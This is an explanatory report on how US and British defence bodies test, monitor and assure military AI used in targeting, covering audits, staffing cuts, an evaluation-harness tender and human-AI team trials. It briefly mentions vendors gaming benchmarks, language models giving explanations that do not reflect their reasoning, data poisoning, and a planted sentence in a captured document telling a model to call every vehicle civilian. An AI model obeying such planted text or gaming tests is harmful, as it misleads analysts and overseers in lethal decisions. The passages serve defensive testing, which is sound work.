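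Testers can't check the training data unless the contract gives them access to it. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for that access. The guidebook warns that standard contract language about "data" may not cover training data, and that "software" may not cover the model itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that four agencies, including the Pentagon, did not systematically collect lessons from earlier contracts that could help purchasing officers. GAO examined 13 AI purchases, four of them at the Pentagon, and 44 related contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It chose the purchases for variety, so the results can't be generalised to all federal AI. The finding about lessons is better supported, because Pentagon officials confirmed that their policies did not require anyone to collect them. The Pentagon agreed to change this.

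### Operating conditions

Under the Department of Defense manual, a programme's test strategy must include accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive further measures from the mission. There is no common pass mark. Testers must define the range of conditions in which the system will work, collect evidence, and justify the performance they expect across that range. They must also consider the consequences of errors. For the detector, they would need to consider missed launchers, which can leave troops exposed, separately from lorries mistaken for launchers, whose drivers can be killed.

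The manual requires tests against enemy attacks on the AI itself. These attacks include data poisoning, in which the enemy corrupts the data that the model learns from, and evasion, in which the enemy deceives the finished model, for example with paint. Developers may have to compress a model to fit on a drone's computer. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression, so a test score from a large server may not be enough.

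A model can also score better on technical tests while its users do worse. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted in March 2025 that technical measures of a component may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For example, a new version of the detector might find 85% of launchers instead of 80% but take 20 minutes longer to process each image. Against launchers that move every half hour, the older version could be more useful.

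Untested conditions are a harder problem for AI than for older weapons. Engineers who measure an aircraft's drag at two speeds can estimate it at a speed in between, because they have a theory of how drag behaves. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that machine learning has no such theory, so testers may need more test points, closer together. They may also need to examine the worst results separately, since a good average can hide them.

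One technique in the guidebook, metamorphic testing, needs no ground truth. Testers change an image in a way that shouldn't affect the model's answer and check whether the answer changes. If the model detects a launcher in the original image but not in a rotated copy, it has a fault, whether or not a launcher was there. This is useful in wartime, when confirmed launchers are scarce. But passing shows only that the model is consistent, and it could still mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher in every version of the image.

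### The people who use the system

The Department of Defense manual treats the human operator as part of the system. Operational testers have to examine how easy the system is to use, how well users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Testers also measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but these are meant to improve the system's development.

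The manual does not require a score for each operator. For example, testers could hide known false alarms in a night shift's images, count how many the analysts accepted, and report one figure for the group. This figure would be good evidence about the group, but the programme could satisfy the manual without knowing which analysts make most of the mistakes.

Suppose ten analysts each review the 63 false alarms that the launcher detector produced in the sparse region. Nine of them accept 5%, or about three each, and the tenth accepts 55%, or about 35. On average the group accepts 10%, which may look tolerable, but on the tenth analyst's shift the commander receives more than five times the average number of false launchers.

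There are fair reasons to test the group. DOT&E has to judge whether a system suits the force, and supervisors can judge their own staff. Individual scores from a short test are also imprecise. If an analyst wrongly accepts three of 63 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 2% to 13%, which is too wide to rank the nine careful analysts. But 63 images are enough to identify the tenth, so the individual results are still worth keeping, even if they are too imprecise to publish as a ranking.

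The Department of Defense guidebook reproduces 13 topics on operators from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, including workload, knowledge of the system's limits, and trust. Trust is well calibrated when users rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants. Analysts who accept 90% of a model's detections when only 40% are correct rely on it too much. Testers are to assess training with representative personnel rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. This is sensible, because a detector that works well with the service's best analysts may work poorly with others. The 13 recommended actions do not include scoring every reviewer.

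The guidebook also recommends checking whether people and machines decided for valid reasons, rather than relying on outcomes alone. An analyst who rejected all 67 alarms in the sparse region would be right about 63 of them, or 94%, but would miss all four launchers. Testers would discover this by counting missed launchers separately from accepted false alarms, or by asking how the analyst decided. According to the guidebook, measures of how well people and AI work together are still evolving.

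The manual gives less attention to what happens after an operator objects. It requires testers to record problems and unexpected outcomes, so an analyst's complaint about a wrong label could enter the test record. But it does not require a programme to record objections as such, who resolved them, or whether the objector was right.

### Monitoring after fielding

Under the Department of Defense manual, testing continues while troops are using a system. The test strategy must include a monitoring plan, and the programme manager must set the criteria for new tests and reports. Test organisations have to help detect changes in the incoming data promptly. They also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. Since each programme sets its own criteria, one might retest the launcher detector after a 2% fall in recall and another only after 20%.

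Detecting a change in the data is much easier than detecting a fall in accuracy. When snow makes images whiter, software can detect the change within hours, but it cannot determine from the images alone whether the detector now misses launchers. A sudden fall in detections is ambiguous, because the enemy may have moved the launchers or the model may be failing to detect them. Analysts have to find out where the launchers are, often using other sources of intelligence.

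Monitoring a fielded AI system is expensive. A conventional programme can shrink its test team once a weapon is in service, but the Department of Defense guidebook says an AI programme needs to keep its testers, tools and facilities. The guidebook also recommends testing the users again after fielding, because people often become less engaged with their work as AI takes over tasks.

### The cuts at DOT&E

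In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, Hegseth told DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), released on 30 June, reports that authorised civilian posts then fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76%. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, so the number of staff fell by about 72%. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the memorandum also eliminated all but one senior executive post, ended contractor support within seven days, and projected savings of $300 million a year.

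DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against waste and abuse in government, put the fall at 99 programmes rather than 92. Even with the shorter list, there are now almost six programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two. This is only a rough measure of workload, because it ignores military staff and contractors, and programmes differ greatly in size.

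A programme that drops off the list still has to follow the manual, and its own service still has testers, but an outside office no longer has to approve its test plans and any exceptions. For the launcher detector, the people who decide whether the independent test set is good enough would then work for the service that wants to use the detector.

DOT&E's coverage is thinnest on one of the faster routes, the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets the services skip some of the usual steps to build prototypes and field new equipment quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of these efforts. In February 2026, however, its oversight list included just 15 of roughly 110 active ones, or 14%. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes,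 told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but did not claim that a particular service had done so.

The action officers also said they had received more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", as Breaking Defense quotes the audit. Gaps in expertise appeared in areas such as electronic warfare. A halt in work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. The loss of workspace probably affects targeting software more than most programmes, because targeting software depends heavily on classified images.

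DOT&E's acting head, Carroll Quade, gave a more favourable account in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. The action officers had just lost colleagues, and Quade serves under the secretary who ordered the cuts, so both accounts come from people with something at stake. The figure of 15 out of 110 doesn't depend on either opinion, but without the equivalent figure for early 2025, it doesn't show how much the cuts contributed. All these counts show that DOT&E has less capacity to check an AI model, but because they cover weapons in general, they don't show how many models have gone unchecked as a result.

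### The argument for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth called it unacceptable that the Pentagon worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ, quotes his argument that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Also in January, a memorandum declared that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force, and the Pentagon's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board and set a goal of deploying new AI models within 30 days of their release.

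The AI models that companies publicize most on release are generative, and the 2024 manual does not cover generative models. A 30-day goal therefore puts the most pressure on the kind of AI for which the Pentagon's operational testers have the fewest agreed methods.

The delays that trouble Hegseth are real. In June 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon expected 79 of its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programme officials often blame the delays on problems that come up during testing. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

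GAO disputes the diagnosis. In its December 2025 report, it argued that programmes begin with unrealistic plans and that tests later reveal the problems. If that is right, a programme that tests less will learn about its faults later, perhaps from the troops. GAO proposes involving testers while a programme is still choosing its approach, testing in repeated rounds, using digital copies of the system, and regularly asking users for their opinions. It reviewed the Pentagon's policies and documents from eight weapon programmes, and visited three test organisations. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending, one of which is the middle tier, largely lacked these practices. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one. GAO did not assess Hegseth's November order because it came too late for the review.

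Releasing an update immediately can be better or worse than testing it first, depending on how often updates are faulty and how quickly users notice the faults. Suppose 100 launchers come into view each day. A sound update to the detector finds 10 more of them a day than the old version, a faulty one finds 20 fewer, and testing takes 60 days and catches every fault. Releasing a sound update immediately finds 600 more launchers over those 60 days. If users take 180 days to notice a faulty update, releasing it immediately finds 3,600 fewer launchers than keeping the old version. Immediate release therefore finds more launchers on average only if fewer than one in seven updates is faulty. If good monitoring exposes a faulty update within 30 days, the loss falls to at most 600, and immediate release is better as long as fewer than half of updates are faulty.

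The example counts only missed launchers. Counting strikes on lorries that the model mistook for launchers would make the case for testing before release much stronger, because going back to an earlier version does not undo a strike. Still, a force that wants to release models quickly has more reason to monitor them well.

Critics put more weight on what happened before independent testing existed. POGO notes that Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after embarrassing failures, including the Sergeant York air-defence gun, and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat. It also notes that the programmes dropped from the list in 2025 include operational testing of the Army's new rifle. These examples make a good case for testing weapons independently, but they are less useful for deciding how long a software test should take, because a software fault can sometimes be repaired overnight while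 a faulty rifle has to go back to the factory.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its responsible-AI policy. The policy comes from a 2021 memorandum whose six tenets stress oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are not a department instruction, though the people who build AI tools understood them to be important. GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions.

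Most of those involved had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, as KJZZ reported. The answers to three questions were less reassuring:

| What officials told GAO | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

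The first row does not show that the four projects without identified risks are safer. They may carry little risk, or they may be so early in development that nobody has looked. A team that has identified risks may have done what it should. To interpret the number, a reader would need to know what the six risks were and what the teams did about them.

The second row is more worrying, because a project's requirements determine much of what its testers check. If nobody requires the launcher detector to work in snow, testers may never try it in snow. Requirements can change, though, and Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage.

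The third row is most relevant to the manual, which requires the test strategy to include a monitoring plan. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may work on another part of the project, or the project may not have a test strategy yet, so the answer doesn't prove that a system will go unmonitored. But it does suggest that monitoring had not become a routine part of planning on those three projects nearly two years after the manual took effect.

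Answers from ten projects can show that such problems exist in the Pentagon, but not how common they are. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, the 95% confidence interval for three out of ten would run from about 11% to 60%, or about 30 to 180 of 300 projects. For the four projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets, the interval runs from 17% to 69%. Projects that auditors choose for their variety or importance may also differ from the rest, and these intervals don't account for that.

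A small survey gives even weaker reassurance. If 5% of projects had a particular serious fault, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Officials were also describing their own projects, so the survey would miss any fault they had not noticed or chose not to mention. It recorded what they knew and reported about policy, and did not measure the error rates of their models or of the people who use them.

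GAO reported that the Responsible AI Division, which helps to manage education about the tenets, had permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, which left three people for more than 300 projects. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that three posts were filled. GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest, although officials on the ten projects had said that more access to expertise would help them use AI responsibly.

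GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and more clearly define the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI policy. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published the report.

### The assessment framework that Congress ordered

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing AI models. A common framework could make results comparable between programmes, for example by requiring every developer of a detector to report its false alarm rate in the same way. It could also require error rates for individual reviewers, which the 2024 manual does not. Its usefulness for targeting will depend largely on whether it covers generative models and whether programmes have to follow it. Programmes would also need trained people to carry out the assessments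 and someone independent to check them, while DOT&E has 30 authorised civilian posts for all the weapons it oversees.

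## The 2026 US tender for testing language models and human-AI teams

The Pentagon's 2024 manual has no procedures for testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence began looking for companies that could supply some of the missing tools, under a programme called Mystic Depot. The DIU is a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The assessment framework that Congress ordered for fiscal 2026 will need similar tools.

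### What the government asked for

DIU issued the tender on 11 March and gave companies until 24 March to respond. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026), DIU wanted an "evaluation harness", software that runs tests on AI systems and records the results. It also wanted a method for writing benchmarks, the tasks and scoring rules that the harness would use. It wanted the harness to work with any AI system, in many programmes, and on networks including classified ones with no outside connection.

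Others in the government had already been working on the problem. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a report for the Pentagon, covered the same kind of tool. In January 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) asked companies for ideas on testing AI for analysis, targeting and other uses. The agency wanted to automate tests throughout a system's life and avoid duplicating other agencies' work.

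The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) usually chooses a supplier in three steps: a short written brief, a pitch and a full proposal. Its *Work With Us* page gives 60 to 90 days as a common time to award. Counted from the deadline, that would have meant an award between late May and late June. DIU does not appear to have announced a winner by October 2026, so outsiders can judge only the requirements.

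### How the harness would work

A command might want a language model to read the folder on a suspected missile launcher and write a short assessment of what the vehicle is, how certain the identification is, and whether civilians are nearby. To test this, the benchmark's developers would first ask analysts what a good assessment must contain. They would then break the job into tasks they can score, such as noticing that two reports describe the same vehicle, and write test folders with known answers.

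The harness connects to each vendor's model and gives it the same folders. It records and scores the answers, then repeats the run under worse conditions. DIU asked for simulated network failures, so the harness might deliver the satellite images but withhold the intercepted calls. A good model would report that the calls are missing rather than write an assessment as confident as before.

The harness also runs automated attacks on the model. For example, it could hide a sentence in a captured document that instructs the model to describe every vehicle as civilian. An enemy who expected a language model to read its documents could do the same. Object detectors don't follow written instructions, so this kind of attack needs its own tests.

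Finally, the harness compares the score with a baseline. ExecutiveGov reported that vendors had to set baselines using open models, which anyone can download and run. If an open model scores 70% and a commercial one 74%, a buyer learns that the commercial product adds little, though both could still be worse than an analyst.

DIU wanted the system to give no vendor or type of model a built-in advantage. This is difficult because the same instructions may suit one model better than another. But if each vendor writes its own instructions, the test partly measures the vendor's skill at writing them. DIU also wanted benchmarks that resist gaming, since a vendor that knows the tasks can train its model on them. The tasks are easier to keep secret if testers run the models on the government's own closed networks.

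Testing rival models on the same tasks matters more when the Pentagon changes suppliers, because a command that replaces the chatbot it uses to rank targets needs to know whether the new one makes different mistakes. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that Anthropic's models had been among the few available in classified settings, largely through Maven. After a contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court, and opened classified environments to eight other firms.

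### Why language models are harder to accredit than detectors

Each accreditation covers a specific purpose. That suits a launcher detector, which is used for one task, but analysts can use the same language model to translate a phone call and to rank 40 possible targets. If an official accredits the model only for summaries, analysts may still use it to rank targets. Accrediting it for general use is also a problem, because no set of tests can cover everything analysts might ask. A programme could instead build software around the model that allows only a few tasks, and seek accreditation for those. That would be easier to test but would give up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

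Many of the tasks also have no single correct answer. Suppose testers score a summary by checking whether it includes ten important facts. One summary leaves out the launcher's model number, and another leaves out the clinic next door. Both score 90%, but the second could lead to a much worse decision. Testers can give the clinic more weight, but experts may disagree about how much. They could also have another language model do the scoring, which is faster but risks missing mistakes that both models tend to make.

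*The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts military work with SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. The labour saved when a model solves one of these problems has a rough price, while strategic and operational results do not.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on a particular folder in 2% of runs, testers who run the folder 50 times still have a 36% chance of never seeing it. They need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Turning off the randomness makes the test repeatable, but a small change in the analyst's wording may still change the answer.

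Vendors also replace their models within months. A harness can rerun its automated tests on each new version, but it helps much less with tests that involve people.

### Comparing people, AI and both together

DIU wanted tests to show whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to a passage quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck. Experts would use the harness to assess workload, ease of use and mission performance in all three cases.

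One such trial might work as follows, with invented numbers. Twenty analysts read folders of images, intercepted calls and reports, each about one vehicle, and decide whether to nominate it as a launcher. The folders come from old cases in which someone later established what the vehicle was. They are split into two sets of 200, matched for difficulty, each with 40 launchers and 160 other vehicles. Ten analysts judge the first set alone and the second with a language model's advice. The other ten use the model on the first set and work alone on the second, so nobody sees the same folder twice. The model also judges all the folders by itself. The table gives average results per 200 folders.

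| | Launchers nominated, of 40 | Other vehicles nominated, of 160 | Minutes per folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 28 | 8 | 30 |
| Model alone | 36 | 24 | 1 |
| Analysts with the model | 35 | 20 | 12 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that its model finds 90% of launchers, while analysts working alone find 70%. But analysts who use the model wrongly nominate 20 vehicles, compared with 8 when they work alone. That is about six wrong nominations for every ten launchers they nominate, up from about three.

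The "model alone" row shows how little the analysts' review achieves. The model wrongly nominates 24 vehicles, and 20 wrong nominations remain after review. Suppose the records show that analysts rejected 6 of the 24 and added 2 mistakes of their own. A commander who knew only that a person had checked every nomination would probably expect far fewer mistakes to remain.

Speed adds to the number of mistakes. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst working alone judges 16 folders and, on average, nominates about two launchers and fewer than one wrong vehicle. With the model, the same analyst judges 40 folders and nominates seven launchers and four wrong vehicles. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many wrong nominations later checks catch and how much harm the rest cause. The result might be better if the command used the saved time to examine each folder more carefully. The organisers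 could test that by giving both groups 30 minutes per folder.

The trial can also measure how often analysts are right when they reject the model's nominations. Suppose they rejected 2 of the 36 launchers that the model had correctly nominated and found 1 of the 4 it had missed, which gives the 35 in the table. In that case, they rejected 8 nominations in all, 6 of them correctly. In war, nobody may ever learn whether a rejected nomination was really a launcher, so old cases with known answers offer a rare chance to measure this.

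If analysts wrote down their own judgement before seeing the model's, the organisers could count how often analysts abandon a correct answer. But writing it down first may make analysts more careful than usual, so the organisers should require it for only some of the folders. They might also add pairs of analysts who work without the model, because a second opinion from anyone can catch mistakes. If a human-AI team does better than a lone analyst, that doesn't prove the AI helped more than a colleague would have.

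The main drawback of the trial is the time it takes. Each analyst would spend 140 hours on it, or three and a half working weeks, while the model alone would finish all 400 folders in under seven hours. The Pentagon's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of release would leave little time to prepare such a trial or study the results. A programme will therefore be tempted to rerun only the automated part after an update, but the earlier team result may no longer hold. If a new version writes more persuasive assessments without being more accurate, analysts may accept more of its errors even though its score in the automated part has not changed.

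### What a team average leaves out

The 20 wrong nominations in the table are an average for 20 analysts. Like the group scores that satisfy the Pentagon's manual, this average can hide large differences between analysts. It would also be 20 if 15 of them accepted all 24 of the model's wrong nominations and the other five rejected all 24 but each made 8 mistakes of their own.

If the organisers kept each analyst's results, 160 other vehicles per analyst would be enough to tell the two groups apart. Neither Peck nor DefenseScoop mentions a requirement to keep individual results. Even individual error rates would apply only to the model and the kind of folder used in the trial, and analysts who joined the unit later would have none.

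### The National Reconnaissance Office's test environment

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, has its own computing facility, the Ultra Dense Environment, made up of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most modern AI. NRO staff use it to test models from the agency and from companies, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* (2026). The agency's outgoing director, Chris Scolese, announced in a 6 May speech, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World’s Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (2026), that the NRO was doubling its GPU capacity that fiscal year.

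More GPUs make repeated tests practical. Running each of the 400 folders 150 times, at a minute per run, would take 1,000 hours on one machine but only ten hours on 100. But more GPUs do not provide the correct answers needed to score the tests. Scolese considered AI that helps design satellites or assign their tasks straightforward to verify, because testers can check whether the system meets its requirements. Even there, he said, it is difficult to prove that the AI found the best possible solution.

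Scolese thought data fusion, which combines images, signals and other intelligence, was much harder to test. Users often need the result immediately, and nature or the enemy may have obscured the evidence. His example of successful fusion, the Red Dot programme, was unusually easy to check. It combined signals and satellite images to mark the probable locations of roadside bombs, and disposal teams then went there and could see whether there was a bomb. People usually can't inspect a suspected launcher deep inside enemy territory in person. Scolese credited Red Dot with "incredible accuracy" but gave no error rate for it or for the agency's current models.

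Scolese wants analysts to understand how a model reached its conclusion when the answer is hard to check. They might learn, for instance, that a model identified a launcher mainly from an old report that analysts had since withdrawn. He acknowledged that explaining AI is still an open research problem. A language model can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer, and analysts may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with reasons. The NRO would therefore have to test whether explanations help analysts reject wrong answers, for example by giving explanations to only half the analysts in a trial.

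The agency could use old cases for such a trial, but they may be easier than current ones. Its testers can use only cases where someone discovered the truth, so the sample will contain too few of the enemy's most successful deceptions.

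## British and NATO assurance of military AI

In November 2024, the British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a single directive that covers most kinds of military AI, including the language models that the Pentagon's manual leaves out. NATO began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023 and bought its own version of Maven Smart System in 2025.

British officials use the word "assurance" for much of what Americans call test, evaluation and accreditation. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how its organisations are applying the directive, defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument. The argument should help a decision maker judge how much confidence to place in a system.

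### Who approves a British system

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a Ministry of Defence directive that applies to all the ministry's staff. It covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images and AI that supports decisions, so both the launcher detector and a chatbot that ranks targets would fall under it. It does not cover search engines or low-risk office tools. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, but version 1.1, from November 2024, still appears to be current. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cited it as the British rule in an article written after September 2025.

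Officials must rate the ethical risk of each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The Army or another large organisation can approve uses with minor or moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body, such as the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

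Who must approve a system depends on its residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". For a targeting model, the main safeguard is usually an analyst who reviews its output. Suppose the launcher detector produces 63 false alarms in the sparse region. If officials assume that the analyst will reject 95% of them, only about three remain, and they might rate the risk as moderate and let the Army approve the system. If the analyst actually rejects half, about 32 remain, and perhaps the decision should have gone to the second permanent secretary. The directive does not expressly require anyone to measure the analyst's error rate before counting the review as a safeguard.

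The directive also singles out "AI in kinetic effects", broadly the use of AI in attacks. High-risk projects of this kind must go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team. It is unclear whether software that only proposes targets counts as kinetic, or whether it needs an Article 36 review. Outsiders also cannot tell where a moderate risk ends and a severe one begins. The ministry has developed a toolkit for assessing ethical risks but has not published it.

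Each large organisation in the British Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated an officer. The officers ensure that their organisation has the right procedures and that someone is responsible for each part of the work. They do not develop, test or certify AI systems, according to the ministry's 2025 report.

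The operator shares responsibility for what a system does. Managers must name the people responsible for other contributions, such as the correctness of the training data. If analysts mistook lorries for launchers because labellers had made the same mistake in the training data, an investigator should be able to find out who was responsible for the labels. When developers hand a system over to the forces that will use it, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

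### The evidence and the safety argument

Under the Ministry of Defence directive, verification shows that AI meets its requirements, and validation shows that it meets the user's needs. This definition of validation is broader than the Pentagon's, because an accurate detector could still fail British validation if it were too slow for its users.

Testers must cover the system's "operational design domain", the conditions its developers designed it for. For the detector, this might be daylight optical images of open desert. Testers must include the edges of the domain, such as dusk, and show that the detector behaves safely outside it, perhaps by warning users when they give it a picture of snowy forest. After an update, testers must check old and new behaviour. Once the system is in service, its users must monitor its performance and the conditions around it.

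Some of the most useful safeguards are only recommendations, which the directive marks with "should" instead of "must". Teams must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data, but the verification data only needs to be collected separately "where possible". If developers split one batch of photographs into three sets, pictures of the same launcher can end up in both training and verification, and the detector may score well because it was trained on pictures of that launcher. The directive also only recommends measuring how much of the domain the tests covered and having an expert make extra checks when AI supports an important or risky decision.

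For AI that affects safety, the ministry also expects a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team must identify the hazards that the AI introduces and address them in the safety case for the wider system. For the detector, the argument might be that false alarms are rare over desert, that analysts catch most of them, and that the software warns users when they apply it outside the desert. A critic can then ask for the evidence behind each claim, which is an advantage over a single test score with no explanation of why it is good enough. But a well-written argument can make thin evidence look stronger than it is, especially if the people who want the system also write the argument.

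When AI replaces human judgement, the directive lets a team argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces, a risk target it calls "Globally At Least Equivalent". To make this argument properly, the team has to measure how often people are wrong and decide how to weigh different mistakes. In the invented trial in the previous section, 20 analysts nominated seven more real launchers and 12 more wrong vehicles when they used the model. That is an improvement only if a wrong nomination matters less than about 0.6 times as much as a missed launcher. The directive does not set such a weight, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

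The ministry also lets teams that can't comply adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note calls the directive in many ways an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. This flexibility is reasonable for a new field, but an outsider who knows only that a project follows JSP 936 can't tell which requirements it has met.

### Operators' competence and the concerns they raise

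The Ministry of Defence had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles when it issued the directive. Leaders must ensure that staff have suitable skills, and must train and supervise them until they do. Training should teach users where a system fails and how far to trust it, and should include unusual cases that force them to work without it. Designers must involve users in testing, and must involve them again after the AI is retrained.

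None of this sets a pass mark for reviewers, so a supervisor could judge an analyst competent without knowing the analyst's error rate, as could happen under the Pentagon's manual.

The directive requires commanders and managers to create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe discussing possible problems with an AI system. It also requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress where AI may affect people's well-being. It refers to an internal policy for reporting ethical concerns, but the public version omits the policy's name. The directive does not itself require anyone to record an analyst's objection to a particular identification, answer it by a deadline or check later whether the analyst was right.

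In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence promised to strengthen its routes for raising ethical, legal and safety concerns. It also praised early examples of responsible-AI officers in working-level posts, who can report incidents and pass problems up to the senior officer, much as units report safety mishaps. An analyst who kept seeing fuel tankers labelled as launchers could tell such an officer. The ministry did not publish how many concerns its staff had raised or what the outcomes were.

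The directive improves on American practice in labelling products made with AI. It requires documents and images to state that AI helped to make them, even if an analyst has since reviewed them, which closes the gap in the NGA's notice.

### What Parliament, auditors and the ministry have found

British scrutiny of military AI has mostly concerned policy, skills and procurement. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution" and to give Parliament more information. The government replied that caution already "mirrors the MoD's approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*.

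In January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* examined whether the ministry was ready to use AI. It found "pockets of excellence", as Computer Weekly reported, but concluded that the ministry still treated AI as a novelty or niche interest. Emma Lewell-Buck, who presented the findings to the Commons, hoped that the ministry would "turn its rhetoric into reality", according to Parallel Parliament's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). She said the committee had not focused on ethical questions because the Lords had already covered them. But the Lords finished their inquiry almost a year before the ministry issued JSP 936, so neither inquiry could examine how well the directive works.

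The National Audit Office, which audits government departments, could fill this gap. Its December 2025 overview of the ministry mentioned AI as a way to raise productivity (National Audit Office, 2025). As of April 2026, its list of defence work includes no apparent audit of military AI. Britain therefore seems to have no equivalent of even GAO's small survey of ten Pentagon projects.

The ministry's own report is the fullest public account of practice. It describes the work as at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and all of them said the shortage of qualified staff was a problem. The ministry also acknowledged that it still had to turn its policy into practical guidance for particular uses. These admissions are more convincing than the report's praise for the ministry's progress, because the senior officers were describing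 their own organisations. The report summarises their statements but does not publish them, and it gives no error rates or count of the systems that officials approved, refused or withdrew.

Outside analysts have found similar difficulties. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements and identified eight areas of difficulty, including whether evidence is adequate and how people interact with AI. They interpreted the directive's text, so their findings concern the rules, not the accuracy of any model. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the duty to monitor AI in service had not carried over into contracts.

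The armed forces are buying targeting software. In May 2025, the Army tried out Asgard, a programme that uses AI to find and strike targets faster, in Estonia, according to *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* (2025), an article by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. In January 2026, the ministry named 26 companies that would work on Asgard's decision-making software over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) reported that the programme had more than £1 billion in backing. JSP 936 applies to this software, but the ministry does not appear to have published Asgard's risk rating, safety case or any trial results.

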